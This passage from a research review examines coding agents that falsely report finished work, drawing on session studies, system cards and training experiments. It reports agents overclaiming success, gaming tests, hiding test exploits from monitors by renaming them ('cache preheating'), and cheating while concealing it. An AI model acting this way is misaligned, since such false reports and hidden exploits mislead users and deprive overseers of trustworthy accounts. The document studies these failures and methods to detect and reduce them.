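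Yang and colleagues classify this as misattributed evidence. The first item in Gao's five-part record, the exact version of the source code, would expose the error. A health check is especially easy to misread this way because the old version of a service usually keeps running normally until the new one replaces it. The agent would have seen the same healthy result if it had never written the fix.

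### What users do after a false report

Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after users challenged a claim, in up to 286 cases depending on the measure.

| Follow-up per case | Average | Median | Exceeded in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded agent time, in minutes | 12.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |

The pull request case shows that correcting a mistaken report can take several steps. The user questioned the agent's report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent inspected it and pushed to another branch name, which changed nothing. It discovered only then that it was using the wrong repository. It pushed to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request had the new commit.

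These figures combine the effect of the false report with the effort of finishing or repairing the work, much of which would have been necessary even if the agent had been honest. They leave out the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user may be testing the software or reading code. They also omit anything the user did before noticing the problem, such as building on a fix that didn't exist.

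Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Leaving out each user's first challenge lowers the 40% to 31%. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report. The other sessions also included many in which nothing had gone wrong.

### A random sample of reports

Complaints reveal only the false claims that users noticed. To estimate how common false claims are overall, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report of work from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond the records. Of those 162, 62 had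 one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The researchers didn't count a missing test alone against an agent. For example, they accepted one agent's statement that `npm install` had created a lock file, although the agent never looked for the file. The command normally creates one, and it had run successfully in a folder without one.

Some of the unfaithful claims were about minor details. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the list had a "Load more" button. A user might not care, or might notice within seconds. The 37% figure includes such slips without distinguishing them from serious errors, such as a false claim that a fix has reached production. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 162 reports contained a serious error.

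A typical report contains several claims, so the share of claims that are unfaithful is lower than the share of reports with an unfaithful claim. Yang and colleagues' published accuracy scores for their automatic detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims used to evaluate it were unfaithful, or about one in five. They point out that neither rate is an estimate for all of SWE-chat. A report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected than one from a session with a single report. They also kept reports in the total when they couldn't settle some of the claims, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones.

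### One action in eleven

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared reports with tool logs in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

Most of this is the effect of summarizing. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could score no higher than 7%. If an agent edited twelve files and said so in one sentence, the method would count one action as mentioned and eleven as omitted. Few developers would want a report that listed every file the agent opened.

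The actions a report omits matter more. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as passing tests or a fixed bug. To check one of these, a reader needs to know which action established the outcome, and the report may not mention it. In some sessions, the agent had taken no such action. One agent reported "All tests pass." after running commands that only searched the text of the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one.

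Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classed 35.3% of the claims in agents' reports as unsupported, using matching rules for some claims and a language model for most of the others. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they found support for 36% of the claims, while the model had found support for 67%. They agreed with the model on only 56% of the claims, not much better than chance. They therefore published the 35.3% figure but drew no conclusion from it about how often reports are false.

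Even an accurate figure would have measured missing support, not false statements. Similarly, a report that leaves out 55 of 59 actions can still be correct about the other four.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared agents' reports with the plans they had stated earlier. When agents followed their plans, their reports matched what they had done. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. This suggests that an agent could claim a step it never took because it had planned to take it. But the comparison covers only the order of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it can't show that a particular report described a planned step that never happened.

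An incomplete report was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports omitted just 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

### What model developers disclose

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours of coding agents that OpenAI employees use, and describes it as usually low in severity. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI's monitor, a model that reads an agent's private reasoning as well as its actions, concluded that the agent knew this was untrue. When someone challenged the claim, the agent found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

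OpenAI predicts how a new model will behave by replaying earlier conversations, replacing the last response with one from the new model, and having another model label the result. Using ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

The card's chart for coding work covers only behaviour that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest bar represents about a quarter of a percent of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This figure is not a rate of false reports, and the chart probably leaves out most overclaims because they usually rank lower in severity.

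OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports low-severity misbehaviour, which the monitor flagged in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. These flags cover many kinds of behaviour, including concealed uncertainty and gamed tests, so the share with a false completion claim must be smaller. Astra's lower rate may be partly due to the simulation, since a model that suspects a test may be more careful. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

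The same card describes a separate test on coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to bring out dishonesty. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's final messages misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra's. The ratio suggests a real improvement, but the test wasn't designed to measure how often either model misleads users in ordinary work.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes another constructed test, in which models had to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The failures were in the material the models had to summarize, so the test doesn't cover the common case in real sessions where nothing has failed yet because the agent hasn't run the right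 check.

The card also covers Anthropic's daily use of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, which identified six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These failures are closer to the problem in Yang and colleagues' cases than a bad summary of a known failure would be. In a later card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. Anthropic based this on the fact that the model more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false, which differs from overstating its own work.

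METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol concerns cheating more than reporting, and it doesn't give a rate of false reports. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted solutions it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. An agent that hides how it passed a test leaves its user with little evidence that the code works. METR also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. For Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable.

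### Why the percentages can't be compared

These figures answer different questions, even when they seem to describe the same behaviour.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% | Breakdowns that drew a complaint | Users' objections |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.3% | Disputed claims that the agent took back | Objections and admissions, checked against records |
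| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | Randomly sampled reports | Researchers' comparison with records |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 9.4% | Actions, averaged over sessions | Claims matched to tool logs |
| OpenAI | 13.6% | Simulated tasks, for Astra | A monitor's low-severity flags of any kind |
| Digital Applied | 4.6% | Fable 5's summaries of a failing session | Anthropic's constructed test |

The 22.6% that Tang and colleagues published in May and the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues published in November are not evidence that misreporting increased. If agents became better at following instructions and nothing else changed, there would be fewer complaints about broken instructions, and the 22.6% would rise without any additional false reports. The 37.2% doesn't depend on complaints, but it would rise if agents wrote longer reports with the same error rate per claim.

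SWE-chat still allows a rough comparison. Yang and colleagues' 1,221 starting annotations come from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. Even if each annotation came from a different session, users visibly challenged a misreport in at most 21% of the sessions. When Yang and colleagues read one report per session, they found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. Many unfaithful claims therefore seem to go unchallenged. Some were probably too trivial to mention, and users may have quietly corrected others or never noticed them.

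The three academic studies are also not fully independent. All of them use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues developed their categories starting from cases that Tang and colleagues had already selected. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the SWE-chat sessions, and nearly all the models in the collection are Claude models. The developers had agreed to publish their logs and worked in public repositories between January and April 2026. Results may differ for private company code or for the models developers use now.

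## Training experiments on rewards for correct fixes and accurate reports

Recorded sessions show that agents overclaim, but they don't show what in training led to it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use small open models, and nearly all evaluate the code rather than the agent's report.

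### How tests become a reward

In reinforcement learning from tests, a model attempts the same task several times. A program runs the task's tests on each attempt and gives it a reward, typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and this repeats for hundreds of updates.

Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

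advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, a task might use the earlier shop rule, free shipping on orders of 50 or more, with tests that again try only orders of 80 and 20.

| Attempt | Advantage with the two tests | Advantage with a third test, for an order of exactly 50 |
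|---|---|---|
| A: correct | +0.58 | +1 |
| B: correct | +0.58 | +1 |
| C: free shipping only above 50 | +0.58 | −1 |
| D: crashes | −1.73 | −1 |

With two tests, training reinforces the wrong patch as strongly as the correct ones. If A and B had made the same mistake as C, all the reinforcement would have gone to wrong patches. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for groups of attempts where this happened while training three small models. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every attempt that passed the training tests failed a second, much larger set. Training on saved runs has a similar weakness, since Rajan found wrong fixes among the patches that developers had kept because they passed tests.

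As on SWE-bench, the agent's final message doesn't affect the score. But if the message is part of the attempt, rewarding a passing patch also makes that message more likely, whether or not it is accurate.

### The apparent-success hypothesis

Some researchers suspect that such training teaches models to aim for work that looks finished to whoever or whatever scores it. In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports seeing AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt has seen this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

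That pattern fits the hypothesis, because unfinished work can look finished mainly where checks are weak. But models also fail more often on hard tasks, so they have more failures to misreport, which could also explain the pattern. The post draws on one experienced user's impressions, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

According to Smyth and colleagues, work by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a clear example of training that rewarded appearance. When the reward came from a judge that looked at a web page's source code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer styling and scripts. A different judge scored what happened when a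 program clicked, scrolled and typed in the running page. With that judge, code length stayed stable and results on test tasks were better.

Testing the hypothesis on reports would require training the same model once with a weak reward and once with a strong one, then counting the false claims in each version's final messages. The next experiments vary the reward in roughly this way, but they measure solved tasks and exploited tests instead.

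### Stronger tests on the same tasks

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 17,861 training tasks built from real repositories. Every task met the usual standard for such data, which is that the tests fail on the buggy code and pass with the reference patch. A model then wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the program that computes the reward. A wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 tasks (30%).

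The researchers managed to strengthen the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. The reference patch had to pass each new check, and each check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, so that it wouldn't simply require the reference patch's details. They then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 4,889 of the tasks with the original tests, and another copy on the same tasks with the stronger tests.

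After 200 updates, the copy with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a held-out set of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The copy with the original tests did not exceed 55.5% in any evaluation through update 350. It did better on the training tasks, however, so a developer who watched only the training scores would have picked the worse model. By update 250, it had solved 40.9% of its tasks on all eight attempts in a group, compared with 29.0% for the copy with the stronger tests.

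Liu and colleagues attribute the gap in training scores to false mastery, meaning tasks that the first copy only appeared to solve. New tests that reject correct patches could also explain some of the gap, although the better held-out score suggests they weren't the main cause. Most of the paper's comparisons use only one training run per condition. The held-out score is a pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, whose tests accept some wrong patches, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the additional solutions were correct.

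Liu and colleagues also found 1,233 tasks whose tests required something that was missing from the issue, and rewrote those issues to state it. They included these tasks in a set of 7,500 on which the issue, tests and reference patch agreed. A model trained on that set beat one trained on 7,500 rejected tasks at all five points of comparison.

### The MBPP experiment

Zhang studied a similar question in the main experiment and found almost no effect. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. Before seeing the results, Zhang preregistered the main comparison and how large a difference would matter.

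Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks under two conditions. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one condition and from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other. Zhang did five training runs of 400 updates for each condition, then tested the models on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

The models trained with the larger sets finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang set as the limit for a small effect. The gap also stayed below that limit in two other model families. Training with the original tests produced 8.37 points more reward, but this inflation had no measurable effect on performance on new tasks.

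Zhang's explanation is that training with weak tests mostly left existing mistakes uncorrected. The proportion of rewarded attempts that failed the larger test sets didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. A scan of the rewarded code found no signs of deliberate attempts to game the tests. This is evidence against the idea that models quickly learn to exploit weak tests, at least at this scale.

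The larger test sets also had faults, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had failed these tests and found that 47.6% contained wrong code. Many of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input the task didn't allow or a time limit. The "hardened" reward therefore also withheld credit from some good programs.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look.

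| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Changes to whole repositories | Short functions |
| Training tasks with tests known to be weak | All 4,889 | 77 of 250 |
| Stronger tests | Designed to reject known wrong patches | Generated separately and used instead of the originals |
| Held-out difference | At least 3.6 points | 0.2 points |

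Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks with weak tests, so they should have seen a larger effect. Zhang also found a larger gap, 1.6 points, on held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. But this comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, five tasks accounted for most of the gap, and the result didn't clearly replicate in the other model families. Neither experiment can show what would happen to a leading model trained for far longer.

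### Running a check with and without the patch

Adding tests to thousands of tasks takes work, and an agent in ordinary use has no such tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents better at testing their own patches, starting with a method that needs no training.

The agent writes a short script that reproduces the bug, then runs it once with its patch and once without. The score depends on how the two results compare.

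| Result of the two runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Fails without the patch and passes with it, the existing tests pass, and the script runs the changed lines | 1.2 |
| Fails without the patch and passes with it, but one of the other two conditions is missing | 1.0 |
| Passes with the patch, but the run without it gives no verdict | 0.3 |
| Passes both times | 0 |

A script that passes both times never triggered the bug, so the search moves to a different location in the code. If the score is at least 1.0, the search can stop.

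With this method, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 264 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues (52.8%). Without it, the same agent solved 234 (46.8%) when given eight attempts per issue, and used about twice as many steps. When the researchers removed the comparison between the two runs but kept the rest of the search, the agent solved 47.4%, close to the eight-attempt result.

Asking the agent to review its own patch worked much worse. With up to three rounds of review and the option to run tests, the agent solved 184 issues, five fewer than a procedure with a single attempt and no review. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code.

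The two-run check would have exposed the useless edit in Yang and colleagues' database session if the script had restarted the server. It would have helped less with Qwen's patch for Django's flush bug, which makes the failing official test pass without repairing the flush call. Comparing the two runs shows that a patch changed the behaviour the script tests, but that may be the wrong behaviour to test.

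### A reward for tests that catch wrong patches

Mohsin and colleagues next trained the model to write better checks. They first had it imitate 5,061 recorded runs on 230 of the issues, with more weight on successful and efficient runs and on those that explored more places in the code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each attempt produced a patch and a test for that patch. The reward was:

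reward = 3.0 × correctness + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

Correctness is 1 if the patch passes the benchmark's own tests and 0 otherwise. The edit term rewards changing a plausible place in the code and trying places that other attempts didn't. The process term rewards reproducing the bug before editing. Both terms range from 0 to 1 and count only if the patch is correct or the verification term is positive.

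The verification term measures how well the agent's test tells right from wrong:

verification = share of incorrect variants detected + 0.5 if the test detects all of them − penalty

Some of the incorrect variants are mutants of the agent's patch, made either by fixed rules or by a separate model. The others are wrong patches from the agent's other attempts at the same issue. A variant counts only if it fails the benchmark's tests, and the agent's test gets credit only if an assertion fails, so a crash earns nothing. The penalty is 0.5 if a wrong patch passes the agent's test and 0.25 if a correct patch fails it.

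Suppose there are eight variants. The last column leaves out the small edit and process terms.

| Agent's patch | Test's verdict on it | Variants detected | Verification term | Correctness plus verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | 1 of 8 | 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 8 of 8 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | Accepts | 8 of 8 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Right | Rejects | 8 of 8 | 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 | 4.25 |

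In the first row, the agent loses reward for having convinced itself that its wrong patch worked. A pass-only reward would have given the patch 0 and ignored the test. In the second row, the agent failed to fix the bug but wrote a test that exposed the failure, which is useful to a user. A wrong patch can earn at most 2.1 and a right one always earns at least 2.75, so an agent can't earn more by writing good tests for a wrong patch than by fixing the bug.

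The penalty alone seems too small to discourage a test that always fails, although Mohsin and colleagues say it stops such a test from looking useful. Under the published formula, the test could detect every variant and lose only 0.25 when the patch was right, as the fourth row shows. The trained model didn't adopt this strategy. In a separate trial, its tests accepted 80% of the correct patches, up from 72% before reinforcement learning.

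A further bonus goes to individual assertions that detect variants. Each variant is worth one unit, adjusted for the kind of fault, and the assertions that detect it share that unit equally. If one assertion detects variants 1 to 4 and another detects 4 to 8, they share variant 4 and earn 3.5 and 4.5 units. Repeating an assertion only splits its credit, so assertions earn more for detecting variants that others miss. The bonus applies when the attempt scored above its group's average and either the patch is correct or the test detects every variant.

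### What the trained tests caught

On the 270 issues kept out of training, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% for the original model to 35.2% after imitation and 43.0% after reinforcement learning. Verifier precision, the share of correct patches among those the model's tests accepted, rose from 23.5% to 26.8% and then to 41.7%.

Most of the patches accepted by the trained model's tests were still wrong, with a precision of 41.7%. Precision depends heavily on how often the agent's patches are correct before testing, and here few were. The tests accepted 80% of correct patches. They also accepted 12.6% of incorrect ones, down from 27.0% before reinforcement learning. These rates imply that only about one in ten patches was correct. If half had been correct, the same tests would have had a precision of about 86%.

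The median test had no assertions before reinforcement learning, so it could fail only by crashing, and it had 11 afterwards.

The researchers removed or altered parts of the reward to see which ones mattered.

| Training after imitation | Solved at first attempt | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correctness and verification, without the assertion bonus | 40.7% | 38.4% |
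| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full reward, but with no incorrect variants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Full reward, but crashes count as detections | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Full reward, but the assertion bonus goes to shuffled assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Rewarding only correct patches made the model better at fixing bugs but hardly improved its tests. A developer who relies on an agent's own tests would therefore benefit less from that training than the benchmark score suggests. The gain in precision also depended on the variants. Without them, the model solved slightly fewer issues than with the correctness reward alone. The differences in solved issues are small, though. The 3.4-point gap between the full reward and the correctness reward is about nine issues out of 270.

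In another comparison, the researchers reduced the weight on correctness. Precision rose to 43.2%, but the share of issues solved fell to 38.9%, so training for better checks can reduce a model's ability to fix bugs.

The tests worked less well on unfamiliar mistakes. They rejected 91% of variants made with the rules used in training, but only 74% of wrong patches written by other systems. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use. The share of issues solved also rose on SWE-bench Pro, from 15.7% to 20.2% during reinforcement learning, but the model solved no DeepSWE tasks before or after. Although the 270 issues were not in the training data, Mohsin and colleagues had studied them while designing the method, so the results on other benchmarks are somewhat more reliable evidence.

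The most serious limitation is that the benchmark's tests determine what counts as correct. Suppose the agent writes a patch like CodeStory's for SymPy, which passes those tests but accepts a point it should reject. If the agent's own test catches this, the reward counts the patch as correct and the test as mistaken, and subtracts 0.25. Variants with the same fault don't count as faulty either, because the benchmark's tests accept them. The method can teach an agent to write tests that agree more closely with the benchmark's, but it can also penalize the agent for catching faults that the benchmark's tests miss.

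### Repairing the tests as training proceeds

Researchers could also improve the benchmark's tests whenever the model finds a way around them. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with several others across 20 training experiments. Most of the experiments used 256 small repositories with deliberate weaknesses, such as test files the model could edit or expected answers it could read.

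Their method works alongside training:

1. The model's attempts receive their normal rewards, even if they exploit a weakness.
2. Automatic checks look for signs of exploitation in what the code does, such as reading a data file during a test or passing only when that file is present.
3. A larger model proposes a repair to the tests or to the program that runs them.
4. The repair goes into use only if the task's requirements stay the same, the exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass.
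5. Where possible, the system applies the same repair to similar repositories.

The researchers measured exploitation during training and then tested each model on 120 new tasks whose weaknesses remained in place.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Exploiting attempts during training | New tasks truly solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Give no reward if a model finds the reasoning or code suspicious | 39.6% | 24.2% |
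| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give no reward if the automatic checks flag the attempt | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the flagged attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training and spread the repairs | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training and spread the repairs | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Removing tasks failed because it soon left only five of the 256. Withholding reward from flagged attempts nearly eliminated exploits, but it also penalized correct but slow programs that timed out during the checks. False alarms did little harm when they triggered repairs, because all 448 repairs triggered by valid solutions failed the conditions in step 4, so the tests didn't change.

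The results strongly favour repairing exploits in the environment, but they are weaker evidence on whether to do so during training or beforehand, since the two approaches differed by six of the 120 tasks. The experiment also reveals little about how often exploitation arises naturally, because the researchers had first trained the model on 3,000 examples of it. The model had four billion parameters and made each edit in a single turn, unlike an agent that works for hours.

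One experiment used 32 tasks that had no such loopholes and only two or three visible tests each, which is much closer to an ordinary weak test suite. In one task, the visible tests used the inputs 3 and 7, and the correct output for both was 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15. To find such cases, the system generated new inputs, looked for ones where passing solutions gave different answers, and added tests for them. This cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 22.3% to 2.1%.

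Repairs helped less when Lu and colleagues began fixing the training tasks of a model that had already learned to exploit tests. Exploitation on those tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two updates, but it remained at 85.7% on new tasks with unrepaired tests. The model had apparently learned to stop exploiting tests only where exploits no longer worked.

### Monitoring how an agent passes

Even a perfect test can't show how an agent arrived at its patch. *The Verification Horizon* describes training in which a monitor reviewed the agent's whole run and reduced the reward if the agent took a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. After each stage of training, a model searched recent runs for new kinds of shortcuts, and the researchers added the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

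Training with the monitor raised the share of tasks that a model passed without triggering it from 40.2% to 60.5%, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The share that the model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The overall pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model trained with the monitor would have ranked lower on a leaderboard based on pass rate.

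The same kind of monitor guided the training and measured the result, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. The model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The result also measures cheating rather than correctness. For example, an agent that copies the developers' real fix from the internet has cheated, even though the user's software will work.

The judge that operates web pages comes closer to testing whether a finished program works. One model plans clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and another model scores recordings of the results together with the source code. The Qwen team used this judge to select the best of four attempts as training examples, which raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. Such a judge could catch a button that does nothing, which a unit test of the button's code might miss, but it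 can still miss any behaviour that its planned actions don't trigger.

### Rewards for the report itself

None of the rewards in the experiments by Mohsin, Liu, Lu and Zhang scores the agent's final message. Mohsin and colleagues come closest with a penalty for tests that give the wrong verdict, which they call an honesty term. But an agent could still write an excellent test and then misreport the result.

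A reward for the message could follow the same principle. Suppose an agent gets 1 for correctly writing "fixed", 0 for "not yet confirmed" and −3 for wrongly writing "fixed". If p is the chance that the fix works, writing "fixed" earns more on average than "not yet confirmed" only when p − 3(1 − p) is greater than 0, which means p is above 75%. The trainer would still need to know whether the fix works, so weak tests would cause the same problems here. It would be easier to score claims that the trainer can verify from the log, such as whether a check ran and on which version of the code.

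Rewards based on wording can teach a model to hide its exploits. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, one monitor read the model's reasoning as well as its code, and attempts it found suspicious earned no reward. The model kept exploiting the tests but admitted it less than a quarter as often as it did without the monitor. For example, it described reading the expected answers from a file as "cache preheating". By late in training, the reasoning matched the code in only 32% of passing attempts, down from 97%. This was private reasoning rather than a message to a user, but the same could happen to reports if agents lose reward for honest admissions and not for vague sentences.

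Developers' reactions could also serve as a reward, since developers respond to what an agent says as well as what it does. The Qwen team had a model label more than 535,000 rounds of conversation between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, then trained on the labels. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Performance improved on five internal coding benchmarks, but the team doesn't report whether the assistant's claims became more accurate.

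There is reason to doubt that they would, because the labelling counts a user who accepts the result and moves on to a new request as giving implicit approval. A convincing false report can lead a user to do just that, and the comparison of complaints with sampled reports in SWE-chat suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. Such feedback may therefore reward overclaims that users miss, even though it penalizes those they catch.

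In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a second message after its answer, when asked, reporting where it had fallen short of its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so an agent that games a test loses no reward by admitting it afterwards. The researchers tested the model in situations involving hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking, and found that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

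Of these tests, the ones for reward hacking come closest to the case of an agent falsely claiming that its code is finished. But they measure whether the confession admits the problem, and the method does not make the agent's first message more accurate. A developer would benefit only if the tool requested the confession and displayed it, and even then the confession could cover only problems the agent had noticed.

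## Trials of verification standards for a "fixed" claim

Most developers cannot retrain the model behind their coding agent, but they can set rules for when it may write "fixed". These rules have to specify which evidence supports which claim. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Anthropic's guide of that name, describes the rules at one software company. It points out that a local test, a successful build, a health check and a user-visible test support different claims, so none can substitute for another.

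### Five claims about one fix

The table applies this idea to the missing-table errors in Yang and colleagues' database session. Each row gives the least evidence that would justify the claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The named test passes on this version | The test's name, the command, its full output and the exact version of the code | Whether the test has anything to do with the missing tables |
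| The reported failure occurs before the change and not after | Starting the server on an empty database produces the errors with the old code but not with the new code | Whether other conditions still cause the errors, and whether the change broke anything |
| Neighbouring behaviour is preserved | The full test suite shows no new failures, and a database that already holds records keeps them | Any behaviour that no test checks |
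| The real components work together | The server and both indexers run against a real database with the project's actual schema and no mocks, and the indexers can store and read records | Whether production has the same settings, permissions and data |
| The deployed version does what the user asked | The running server reports the new version number, and the user's own task succeeds on it | Rare inputs, later changes, and anything the user wanted but didn't mention |

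An agent can report before it has evidence for all five claims, as long as it claims only what it has evidence for and lists the rest as unchecked. The database agent had only made the edit, so it had evidence for none of the five. The agent that tested the OpenCode plugin with a mock client had evidence for the first claim but reported something close to the fourth. Gao's proposed five-part record would fit in the evidence column.

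### Reproducing the failure

The second row requires the same before-and-after comparison that helped agents check their patches in Mohsin and colleagues' experiments. TestJack's witness tests apply similar logic to finished patches. Other trials support reproducing a failure before fixing it. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws and runs the code to confirm each suspected flaw before repairing it. This step removed 61% of the false alarms. Without it, unnecessary repairs rose by 132% and the overall success rate fell by 9.6 percentage points.

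*SWE-Doctor* (2026) gives agents information from tests that reproduce the reported bug. On SWE-bench Pro, it solved 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more issues than two simpler agents, but it cost an average of $0.64 per issue, compared with $0.52 and $0.40 for the other two. On SWE-bench Verified, it roughly doubled the cost, to $0.43.

But these methods need tests that capture the right behaviour. In September 2026, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, showed that generated tests can make an agent worse at fixing bugs. Their system works in four steps:

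1. A test agent reads the issue and the original code, and writes a test without seeing any patch.
2. The system accepts the test only if it runs properly and fails on the original code.
3. A repair agent writes a patch, and the system runs the test on it.
4. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't change the test. If the test passes, the work is finished.

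The researchers ran the same repair agent, using the open model Qwen3.5-35B, with tests from different sources. They then scored the final patches with SWE-bench Verified's official tests.

| Source of the tests | Issues with a test that fails on the original code and passes with the reference patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | n/a | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
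| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | All | 69.4% |

The system accepted only tests that had failed on the original code. When a patch passed, the agent could have accurately reported that its test failed before the change and passed after it. But a test can fail on the original code because it checks for behavior nobody asked for. A correct patch will fail that test too, and the agent may then revise the patch until the code does the wrong thing.

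Tests can also miss the same bug as the patch. Tao and colleagues give the example of a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may write both a patch and a test for non-empty lists, and the test will pass despite the bug. Using a separate test agent makes this less likely, but both agents can still misread the issue in the same way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed engineering simulations and found that in 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption.

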